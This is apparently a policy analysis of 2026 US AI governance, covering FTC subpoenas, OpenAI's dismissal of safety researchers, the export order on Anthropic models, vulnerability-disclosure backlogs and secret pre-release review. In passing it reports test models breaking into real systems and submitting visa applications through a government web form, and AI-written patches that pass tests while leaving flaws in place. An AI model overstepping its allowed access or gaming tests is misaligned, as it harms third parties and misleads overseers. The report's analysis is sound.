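Individual members of Congress cannot force a company to answer such a letter, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. Each was more than 50 pages long and covered documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News, whose article *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over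 safety incidents* reported that the investigation had begun in the summer.

The FTC investigates unfair or deceptive business practices, so it can use the marketing materials it requested to compare what the companies told customers about safety with their internal records. This is a better check on whether the companies are being honest than a letter, but it is less suited to deciding how securely a company should test an unreleased model.

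### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

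OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak recalls being told, in conversation but not in writing, that OpenAI fired him for how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said that OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email, but that the company had let her do so for recruiting. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied wrongdoing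 in their dealings with METR and warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. The reason Wang was given has no obvious connection to METR, which makes a single explanation for all three dismissals less likely. Korbak may have broken a confidentiality rule while telling METR something it needed to know.

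The dismissals don't cast much doubt on METR's findings, which came out in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) states that, apart from cases it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. However, the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and focused on 7 to 13 July, so they mostly did not examine the warnings the company had missed in May and June.

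The effect on future investigations is a greater concern. Outside evaluators need employees to tell them where to look, and an employee who fears dismissal will probably say less. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. Anthropic's agreement with METR expressly allows its employees to share confidential information. A written rule like that would make it easier to judge whether someone in Korbak's position had gone too far.

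### Did unauthorised access lead to stricter rules?

The reasons officials have given in public offer little evidence that the April access made them want tighter control.

| Action (2026) | Main reason given |
|---|---|
| June: export order | A jailbreak and the models' abilities |
| August: House letters | Models breaking into real systems during tests |
| October: FTC subpoenas | Possible consumer protection violations, with questions about safety incidents |
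| October: White House reporting requirement | An Anthropic test model's use of government systems |

None of these reasons involves the April access, though the FTC's request for documents on security incidents may be broad enough to cover it. The best evidence linking unauthorised access to stricter rules is the anonymous claim that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos before the June order. If the claim is true, unauthorised access contributed to that order, the harshest measure so far.

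On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form. The department processed none of them. The next day the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House body, announced that AI companies must report security incidents and fix them. Its statement specified no penalties, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

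This was a change of tone from 7 August, when President Trump, after the July incidents were public, accused lawmakers of wanting to regulate the industry "out of business". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that as late as 29 September the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The break-ins at private companies had therefore not been enough to produce a reporting requirement.

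The visa applications may have mattered because they involved the government's own systems. Officials may also have lost patience as the incidents accumulated. Mills (2026) had reported in *Scoop* in late September that leading AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. These events came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

The April access may have had less influence because it had no known victim, and it also raised a different problem. The Hugging Face break-in involved no customer, so it is poor evidence for vetting customers more strictly. A rule requiring sealed test environments might not have stopped a contract worker's friends from using that worker's access.

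A regulator has good reason to consider the April access and Anthropic's test incidents together. Both involved outside evaluators, and Anthropic was slow to notice each, which suggests a lasting weakness in how it supervised those firms.

### Will companies keep reporting?

Most of what the public knows about Anthropic's incidents comes from Anthropic, and the letters, subpoenas and reporting requirement all came after companies had disclosed failures. If companies are punished for the failures they disclose, they could start to disclose less.

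The strength of this effect depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a company $2 million in legal fees and lost business, while hiding it costs $10 million if the truth comes out. Hiding it is cheaper on average if the chance of exposure is below 20 per cent. OpenAI's chance was probably close to 100 per cent, because Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Anthropic's was much lower. Anthropic's disclosure is therefore better evidence of candour than OpenAI's, and penalties are also more likely to discourage disclosures like it.

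A regulator can discourage companies from hiding incidents by penalising concealment much more heavily than the incident itself. But a company can still avoid having anything to report by not looking for incidents. Anthropic chose to search its 141,006 runs, but a duty to report known incidents would not have required it to.

The present US arrangement gives companies another reason to hesitate before reporting an incident to the Super Intelligence Force. Andrew Ferguson, who co-chairs the force, also chairs the FTC, which may investigate the company that reports.

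So far, scrutiny has not stopped disclosure. Anthropic reported the visa applications after receiving the House letters, and about a week after *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) described the FTC's investigation. This is only one case, and Anthropic may have expected someone to find the applications because the State Department already had them in its system.

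The June dispute probably reduced developers' trust in the government as well. Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards with officials and still received the order, so another developer could reasonably conclude that cooperating before a release offers little protection afterwards. That developer might then share fewer early results or play down jailbreaks for fear of a shutdown.

Anthropic's behaviour since June doesn't show such a retreat. The promises it made to end the dispute are weak evidence of trust, because the Commerce Department could still reimpose the order. Reports that a company hasn't promised to make are stronger evidence. Anthropic's report of the visa applications may be an example, since they were neither a jailbreak nor misuse by a customer, the two things it had agreed in June to report quickly.

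## How strong are the arguments for strict state control?

Under strict state control, a public authority makes the final decision on whether a developer may release a powerful model, and perhaps on who may use it. The case for such control applies even to honest developers, because a company that promptly reports every failure may still have the wrong incentives or lack information that only a government has.

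### Who bears the harm

If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss. They would probably struggle to get compensation from the developer, because the criminal chose to attack and it may be unclear which model wrote the exploit. The developer therefore has less reason to want a release delayed than the public does. Suppose, with invented figures, that another month of testing would cost a company $50 million in lost sales and prevent $200 million in expected damage. The delay would be worthwhile overall, but a company that expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage would lose $50 million to save $20 million.

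Anthropic's Dario Amodei makes the public safety case by comparing AI with cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated (*Policy on the AI Exponential*).

One reply is that courts could make developers pay for the damage and leave release decisions to them. This would work badly for the largest losses, since a company can't pay out more than it is worth, and for attacks that nobody can trace. A better reply is that outsiders also get much of the benefit. Everyone who installs a patch for a flaw that Mythos found is safer, and most of them pay Anthropic nothing. A developer may therefore restrict a model too much or too little. The original argument shows that a company's incentives differ from the public's, but not that it will always release too early.

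Competition is a more specific reason to expect early releases, because a company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5 while Anthropic restricted a comparable model. Competitive pressure would explain Anthropic's abrupt decision to release Fable in June, though the decision may simply have come when its new safeguards were ready.

A rule for all developers would reduce this pressure, because nobody could gain by going first. But it would not bind developers outside the government's reach. It also need not give the state a veto, since a shared minimum standard for safeguards might be enough. Uren (2026), in *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation*, argues against strict regulation for now but expects the US administration to settle on consistent release policies for all companies.

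### Secret intelligence and private gatekeepers

Governments also know things about attackers that developers don't. For example, an intelligence agency might learn that a foreign spy works for an approved customer. Senator Mark Warner's proposed Secure AI Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to frontier models at least 21 days before release, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The agency could then compare the models' capabilities with its own intelligence on foreign hackers.

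But an agency that knows of a threat can often warn the developer. When US officials became worried about a South Korean company with access to Mythos, Anthropic withdrew the access without an order. Officials need the power to give orders only if they cannot reveal what they know, or if the developer hears the warning and disagrees. Both situations are plausible, and the anonymous claim that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos before the June order may be an example of the first. But the developer would then have to obey an order based on evidence it cannot examine.

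Others object to a private company deciding who gets access. Anthropic picked the first organisations to get Mythos Preview by itself, and reportedly left out CISA. RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access, but it objects to companies setting their own tiers and asks what published criteria tiered access should follow.

This is a good argument against a company deciding alone, but it applies to a government department too. Uren cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to another 70 companies. Those companies had no obvious way to appeal against either Anthropic or the White House. Published criteria and a right of appeal would meet most of RUSI's objections, whoever made the decision.

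### The open letter and the needs of defenders

On 14 June, two days after the order that took Fable and Mythos offline, 54 security professionals sent an open letter to Lutnick and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The signatories included Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, and Joe Levy, who runs the security company Sophos (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*). SC Media later reported more than 100 signatories.

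They agreed that the models were "quite good at finding flaws and weaponizing exploits", but argued that other models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi, had equivalent abilities. They pointed out that any assistant that helps people write secure code must be able to recognise insecure code. They considered it dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders while adversaries were advancing quickly.

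These claims are in some tension. If other models are just as good, defenders lose little when Fable goes offline, but if Fable is much better, attackers would gain from it too. The signatories could reply that many models can do the simple tasks in Amazon's jailbreak report, while Fable is better at harder defensive work. That is plausible, but they would then be conceding that Fable has abilities worth keeping from attackers, so the letter's claim that there was no "real risk" to justify the order goes too far.

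Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not". This is a fair criticism of a shutdown that applies to everyone, but it is much less convincing against a scheme that approves defenders and keeps others out, because its rules restrict attackers more than defenders. Defenders who don't qualify or never apply would still lose out, such as a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program.

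The signatories asked the government to lift the order and commit to "an open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing risks, not to stay out of AI. Their letter is therefore evidence against the way officials acted in June, but it is weak evidence on whether a well-designed licensing system would be worse than none.

### How long does a restriction stay useful?

Control over one model also loses value as rivals catch up. Uren cites Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, who used a system that coordinated older commercial models and open-weight ones to rediscover flaws that Mythos had found. Uren concludes that the gap between a novice with a new model and an expert with an old one is smaller than it seems, and that holding a model back for 90 days would probably achieve less than officials hope. However, rediscovery may be easier than discovery, because someone who knows that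 a program contains a serious flaw already has a good idea where to look.

Riegler and colleagues describe restricting a model as "necessary but not sufficient". They would also require whoever builds the system around a model to assess the danger. Current regulation does not clearly cover these builders.

A restriction is useful for a limited time because rivals catch up, but a few months could still matter a lot if defenders use them well. A simple calculation shows how much the value of this delay depends on the speed of repair.

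**Illustration with invented figures.** A restricted model finds 1,000 flaws on its first day. Attackers get an equally good model after six months. Until then, only the approved users know about the flaws, unless someone gains unauthorised access. If defenders repair a fixed number each month, the number still open is

flaws open = 1,000 − (repairs per month × months passed).

| | 100 repairs a month | 20 repairs a month |
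|---|---|---|
| Open after 6 months, when attackers catch up | 400 | 880 |
| Open after 1 month | 900 | 980 |
| Open after 4 months | 600 | 920 |
| Extra flaws exposed if intruders get in after 1 month | 500 | 100 |
| Extra flaws exposed if intruders get in after 4 months | 200 | 40 |

At 100 repairs a month, the head start protects users from 600 of the 1,000 flaws, leaving 400 for attackers to use when it ends. An early leak is much worse than a late one. Intruders who get in after one month can use 900 flaws, 500 more than if there had been no leak, while those who get in after four months can use 600, or 200 more.

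At 20 repairs a month, the head start protects users from only 120 flaws, and an intrusion after one month exposes them to 100 of those. The leak still does harm, because it gives the intruders five extra months to use the 880 flaws that would have been open anyway, and a hospital is worse off if it is attacked in May rather than October. But most of the damage comes from those 880 flaws, which nobody was going to fix in time.

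The calculation exaggerates the harm of a leak by assuming that intruders can find everything the approved users found. It also exaggerates the benefit of the head start by assuming that software users install every repair immediately.

### Anthropic's public ledger

Anthropic's public ledger of the flaws its models have found in open-source software provides a rough check on these figures. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, reviewed the 2 November version and counted 217 flaws marked fixed, 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, and 193 that it had not yet reported (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). By this count, maintainers had fixed only about 4 per cent of the flaws reported to them.

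Garrity's figure is probably too low. On the same date, Anthropic (2026) stated on its disclosure dashboard that maintainers had patched 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, about 12 per cent. The German site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the two sources and found that Garrity had counted only ledger entries marked "fixed". The ledger also seems to be incomplete, since Garrity's own research in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributes 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic, more than twice the number marked fixed.

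On 22 May, an earlier version of the dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches, according to a post on the security mailing list of Openwall (2026). Maintainers patched another 532 flaws over the next 5.4 months or so. That is roughly 100 a month, which happens to be the faster rate in the illustration. But Anthropic reported about 650 new flaws a month over the same period, so the number of unpatched reports rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. At their current pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear that backlog, even if no new reports arrived.

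The same formula applies to the ledger's figures. If developers start with 5,087 flaws and repair 100 a month, 4,487 are still open after six months, so the head start protects users from about 12 per cent of the flaws. Intruders who got in after one month would find 4,987 open. That is 500 more than attackers would find after six months, as in the illustration, but an increase of only 11 per cent. The calculation assumes that Anthropic found all the flaws on one day, when in fact it found them gradually, but it still shows that the slow pace of repair has limited the value of the head start for open-source software far more than one leak could.

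The ledger probably makes Project Glasswing as a whole look less successful than it is. KIberblick points out that it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own products. Anthropic reported in an earlier update that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual. Companies with paid security teams can probably make better use of a head start than volunteers can.

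Many of the unpatched reports may also describe minor flaws, or none at all. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an independent check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, analysed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5 per cent of a set of findings as critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent. Garrity has also found evidence of real attacks using only two of the 442 vulnerabilities. The backlog is therefore less dangerous than its size suggests, but the head start also protected people from less danger.

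Some of Garrity's criticism is mistaken. Ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to about 1,650 in two months, and he took this as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. He had better evidence in September, when he found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. If defenders can find the same flaws independently, attackers may be able to as well, and the head start may be shorter than it looks.

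Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October the company's models had found over 29,000 possible flaws, but people had reviewed only about 6,000. To reduce this backlog, Anthropic has let maintainers request scans and sort the results themselves, which moves some of the work to people who are already short of time.

AI may not speed up the repairs much either. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complicated flaws. The models seldom closed every route of attack without changing how the program behaved. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added checks that passed the tests but left the cause in place. Six difficult cases can't show how the models would do on ordinary flaws, and newer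 models may do better, but for now expert maintainers need to check their patches.

These findings weaken the case for long restrictions. In the formula, doubling the repair rate protects as many people as doubling the head start. A government has little influence over when foreign developers catch up, but it can pay people to review and repair open-source software. At the rate in the ledger, an extra three months of restriction would allow about 300 more repairs. Doubling the repair rate for six months would add 600, without restricting access to the model.

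### Skill, favouritism and secrecy

A government that controls access to AI models needs to understand them. Amodei mentions an old argument, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. Events in the spring of 2026 offer some support for this argument. Uren finds it odd that the White House opposed wider access to Mythos Preview but made no similar announcement about GPT-5.5.

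The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, considers export controls the wrong tool for a model that runs in the cloud. Inspectors can track a physical product by its serial number and visit the buyer, but a user of a cloud model can hide their location with commercial software. The June order also did not stop an American from forwarding the model's answers abroad.

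R Street is right about June, but a government could require identity checks in future. Anthropic has accepted government photo ID from individual security professionals since October. Such checks would make a nationality rule possible, though people could still get round it by forwarding answers. R Street's objection is therefore mostly to a badly chosen tool, and a regulator with technical staff might choose a better one. Governments can hire such people, as CAISI and UK AISI have done, though UK AISI's accident in July shows that skilled staff also make mistakes.

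Favouritism is harder to fix by hiring. R Street warns that the June order created a "standing policy tool" that any administration could use against a company it dislikes. Officials have denied acting out of hostility to Anthropic, but a company can't easily rule out a hidden motive, and suspicion alone may change how it behaves. RUSI expects that without shared standards, each developer will negotiate with the government separately, and that a company in a weak position will struggle to refuse an officially voluntary request.

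RUSI describes the larger trend as securitisation, a security studies term for treating an issue as a threat so urgent that a small group can decide on exceptional measures outside normal political debate. RUSI accepts that frontier AI deserves some attention from security agencies, but objects that a narrow circle increasingly decides who may use the models, on terms outsiders cannot see.

RUSI warns that countries fearing a sudden loss of access may build their own models or adopt open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. R Street makes a similar prediction. If they are right, a strict American policy would move some users to models that nobody can withdraw. The effect is hard to measure because several of the national projects RUSI mentions began before the June order. RUSI also worries that attention to closed frontier models distracts from basic protections such as secure logins. That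 worry seems reasonable given the NCSC's November account of attacks through known weaknesses.

Secrecy makes both incompetence and favouritism harder to correct. A company that doesn't know the evidence against it can't show that the evidence is wrong. In June even members of Congress had to ask for the reasons for the order afterwards, in a letter that called it "a significant new application of export control authorities" (Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026)). The US government also classifies the threshold at which it asks to see a model before release.

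Supporters of control can reply that publishing intelligence may expose its source. This justifies keeping some evidence secret, but not hiding the criteria for a decision or denying the right to appeal. A judge could examine the secret evidence privately, and officials who have to explain their decisions to a judge may also make fewer mistakes. RUSI contrasts the American approach with the EU's AI Act, which gives the AI Office power to request information and evaluate models under published rules.

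### Why Anthropic wants a power to block releases

Anthropic argued for a government power to block unsafe models two days before it received the order. In his essay of 10 June, Amodei proposed basing AI regulation on the approach of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Qualified outside testers would examine the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks.

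The company's *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published with the essay, would apply the rules to developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research and development. An agency could act if a developer had not completed the required evaluations, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines, stop further releases and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

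According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), this goes further than OpenAI's proposal, published eight days earlier, in which the evaluator cannot block a release.

In its statement on the June order, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The framework lists several possible limits on the agency's power, which lawmakers could combine. The table compares them with what happened in June.

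| Limit in Anthropic's framework | The June order |
|---|---|
| The agency may act only on listed failings, not on its own view of the risk | Commerce acted after Amazon reported a jailbreak, and gave Anthropic only verbal evidence |
| The agency must ask a court for the remedy | The order took effect immediately, without a court |
| Equally capable models must meet the same standard | Only Anthropic received an order |
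| The developer can get a quick review by a judge | The order ended before any judge had ruled on it |

The two positions are consistent. Someone can support giving police the power to search houses and still object to a search without a warrant. The essay's date also shows that Anthropic did not invent its support for regulation to make its complaint look reasonable.

The difference is smaller in an emergency. The framework would permit temporary measures against an imminent catastrophe, but they would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them. An agency that sincerely believed in such a danger might therefore have taken Fable offline in June under Anthropic's own rules, though Anthropic would have known that the agency had to prove its case by a deadline.

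One weakness of Anthropic's proposal is that an agency couldn't block a model because of secret intelligence alone. Since the agency can't act on its own assessment of risk, it would first have to persuade an outside evaluator or give the evaluator the intelligence. This limit would protect against arbitrary orders, but it would also remove much of the benefit of the government's secret knowledge. A separate emergency power, reviewed by a judge who can see the evidence, might be a better compromise.

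Anthropic has a commercial interest in a common rule, which would also bind competitors that release models sooner. Burdening small rivals is less likely to be its aim, because its proposed size thresholds would exempt them. But the thresholds would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model, so Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on a model's abilities may eventually be necessary.

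### The case for watching first

In May, Uren recommended that the US government "spend a little time watching and learning" before imposing strict rules. He wanted to know how many zero-day flaws each new model uncovers, how serious those flaws are, whether companies are patching them, how well older and open-weight models do, and whether the leading developers are behaving responsibly. Rules written without this information might restrict the wrong models or miss the most dangerous uses.

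The main objection is that waiting can also do harm. Amodei refers to the Collingridge dilemma, that people often can't predict a technology's effects until it is too late to control them easily. He says that Anthropic preferred transparency rules in 2025 because the risks were still unclear, and that Mythos Preview changed this. So Amodei and Uren agree that evidence should come before strict rules, but disagree about whether there was enough of it by mid-2026.

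Uren's case was stronger in May than it is now. Since then, UK AISI has measured how far open-weight models lag behind, Anthropic's ledger has at least partly answered the question about patching, and the test incidents in July have revealed serious lapses at several organisations. Much of this information came from developers, who could stop publishing it, so a government that wants to watch before it regulates still needs a rule requiring companies to report what they find.

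### What a leak changes

An access failure such as the one in April could be a reason for tighter state control, for better private security, or for giving up on restriction. The earlier illustration suggests that leaks alone are a weak reason to give up. If a model is certain to leak after one month, and defenders repair 100 flaws a month, 900 of the 1,000 flaws are still open when the intruders get it. An immediate public release would have exposed all 1,000 to everyone. If the chance of a leak is 50 per cent, the expected number of flaws open when outsiders first get the model is 650.

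Slow repair is a better reason to limit restrictions on access. At 20 repairs a month, a six-month restriction protects users from only 120 of the 1,000 flaws, even if nobody gets around it, and many defenders go without the model during that time. At some point the harm to those defenders outweighs the benefit.

State control over who gets access would probably not have prevented the April case. A government that approved organisations one by one could easily have approved the evaluation firm whose contract worker's access the group used. To prevent the case, the government would have needed to check whether the firm and Anthropic had proper security controls on individual accounts.

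Better private security is the most direct remedy, but the state has a good reason to require it. If a vendor is careless with a restricted model, most of the harm falls on people who have no contract with the vendor or the developer. A required standard, with inspections and fines, would give both companies more reason to be careful. A power to suspend access would then be useful against a developer that repeatedly failed to meet the standard.

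Anthropic's framework would require evaluators and other outside parties with privileged access to protect that access in proportion to the damage a breach could do. It would also require developers to report the theft of weights even if nobody was hurt, which California's law does not require. But that reporting duty would not have covered the April access, since there is no evidence that the group took any weights.

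## How does the US government review models before release?

The US government reviews models before release under a voluntary system, which President Trump set up by executive order on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department blocked Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic proposed in June that an agency be given the power to block releases, but Congress has not granted that power to any agency. The administration has kept the detailed rules of the voluntary review secret, so the public knows the system mainly from the order, press reports and the case of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model whose general release waited for official approval.

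### Executive Order 14409

CAISI was testing models by agreement before the order. In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it examine their new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Some officials seemed to want more than voluntary testing. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that they had publicly likened the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that decides whether new medicines can be sold.

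The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA and others. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, has only a consulting role.

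The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will use it early.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", although press reports often describe them as a period before public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model before the public does. If a developer handed over a model on 1 March, its partners might get it on 31 March, and if they had exclusive access for a month, the public would get it around the end of April.

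UK AISI estimates that the best open-weight models are only 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, so a full month-long review would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead before any partner could start looking for flaws. The actual loss is probably smaller, because a developer can finish its own tests while the government runs others.

The best-known clause states that "nothing in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Tech Policy Press reads this as explicitly forbidding the FDA approach, but the clause only prevents officials from using this section of the order as the source of such a power. They can still use a different law, and another clause preserves agencies' existing authority. The export order of 12 June therefore complied with the wording of the June policy, though it hardly fit the policy's intent.

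The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, with volunteers from industry, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The clearinghouse could be more useful than the review, because maintainers have patched only a small share of the flaws Anthropic has reported.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a few chosen partners on 26 June, while Fable was still offline. In its announcement, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the company said it had planned a wider launch but was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light for a broad launch".

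The table follows a model through the process and compares the order with what happened to GPT-5.6.

| Step | Under the order | Not public | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The developer asks whether its model is covered | The threshold | OpenAI showed officials its plans and the model's capabilities |
| Testing | The government may have access for up to 30 days | The tests, and what starts the clock | OpenAI's statement mentions no government tests |
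| Findings | Officials share assessments "as appropriate" | The findings | No public explanation of the request or the approval |
| Early users | The developer and officials choose partners together | The criteria | A small group, whose participation OpenAI shared with the government |
| Wider release | No role for the government | The grounds for any approval | Approval reported on 8 July |

The last row is the most important because officials reportedly decided when GPT-5.6 would go on general sale, although the order gives them no say over that timing.

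The government's role in choosing the early users is less clear. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes them as entities "vetted by the federal government", which suggests that the government could reject a name. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with officials. That may have been only a courtesy, though few companies would have ignored an objection that month.

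The review of GPT-5.6 is an imperfect guide to the present system because the agencies had until 1 August to finish their framework, and officials may have been improvising. De Mooy (2026), a consultant on AI policy, writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the case did not establish when the 30 days start, what justifies an extension or what happens when time runs out. De Mooy accepts that some review of such models is reasonable, but wants a fixed maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power.

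De Mooy also reports that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. If so, outsiders lost their main way to check whether the government's evidence supported its concerns just as the review began.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra in September and Fable 5.2 in November. It is not publicly clear which of them the government reviewed, for how long or with what result. The clearest later sign of official involvement is that, since October, Anthropic and the government have jointly reviewed applicants for the top tier of Anthropic's verification programme. These reviews decide whether individual customers qualify for that tier, not whether the model may go on sale.

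### The August framework

The administration finished its framework at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An official said the government was talking to "many more" companies than those three. On 4 August officials went through the framework with invited firms, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that uninvited companies did not know its contents.

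The best public account of the review's scope is Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). Reports suggest that the review applies to models that are closed-source, state of the art and a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing told Fortune that officials had not clearly defined "state of the art" or "a risk to national security". A developer may therefore struggle to tell in advance whether its model is covered, although it can ask.

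If the reports are right, leaving open models out of the review is a strange choice. Since nobody can withdraw published weights, a review before release may be the government's only chance to act. Perhaps officials thought that American open-weight models were too far behind the frontier to matter, or did not want to discourage their release while Chinese ones were spreading.

Officials also asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. The safeguards are nearly complete by then, which helps reviewers judge the product, but the government doesn't see the model during the months when the developer is training it and using it internally. A thief could take the weights in that period, and an unreleased research model caused most of the damage in July's break-in at Hugging Face. Finding a serious problem just before launch is also awkward, because the company has usually made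 its launch plans by then.

Little is known about sharing models with foreign governments. The order does not mention them, and Axios could not establish whether any would qualify as trusted partners (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). The EU declined to comment to Axios, and Britain did not respond. In mid-October, Conner (2026) still listed as unresolved whether the framework rules out such sharing (*The Many Open Questions*). UK AISI published tests of both Astra models on 1 December, which suggests there is no complete ban. The published tests do not show whether British testers got the models before release, when the results would have been most useful.

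People who support some kind of review have criticised the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called it "baffling" in Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups urged Trump to publish the framework (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). Smaller developers told Fortune they worried customers would come to prefer "government-approved" models from the largest firms.

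There is a reasonable case for classifying the tests, because foreign intelligence services could learn from published tests what the United States can measure, and developers might train their models to score below the threshold. These reasons don't justify classifying the procedure. De Mooy points out that export controls have long combined secret methods with public thresholds, such as encryption key length. For AI, she suggests a public screen based on computing power or capability, followed by classified tests. She would combine a computing power screen with other checks, because on its own it would miss models that become more dangerous through cheap further training.

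### The Super Intelligence Force

A second arrangement, also voluntary, has developed alongside the review. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

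The companies promised to set up "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to assess whether they work, and have a board committee at each company review the results. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the accord as adding that "it may make sense to codify these steps" eventually.

Days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, to oversee federal policy in this area. The name follows another order of 29 September, which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in government use (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the force. Its vice chairs are Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and the FTC's Andrew Ferguson.

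The Super Intelligence Force has a broad mandate. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes its job as coordinating federal AI policy and dealing with industry and public groups. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes Trump as saying it would "ensure that America continues to lead the World". Neither description includes approving models.

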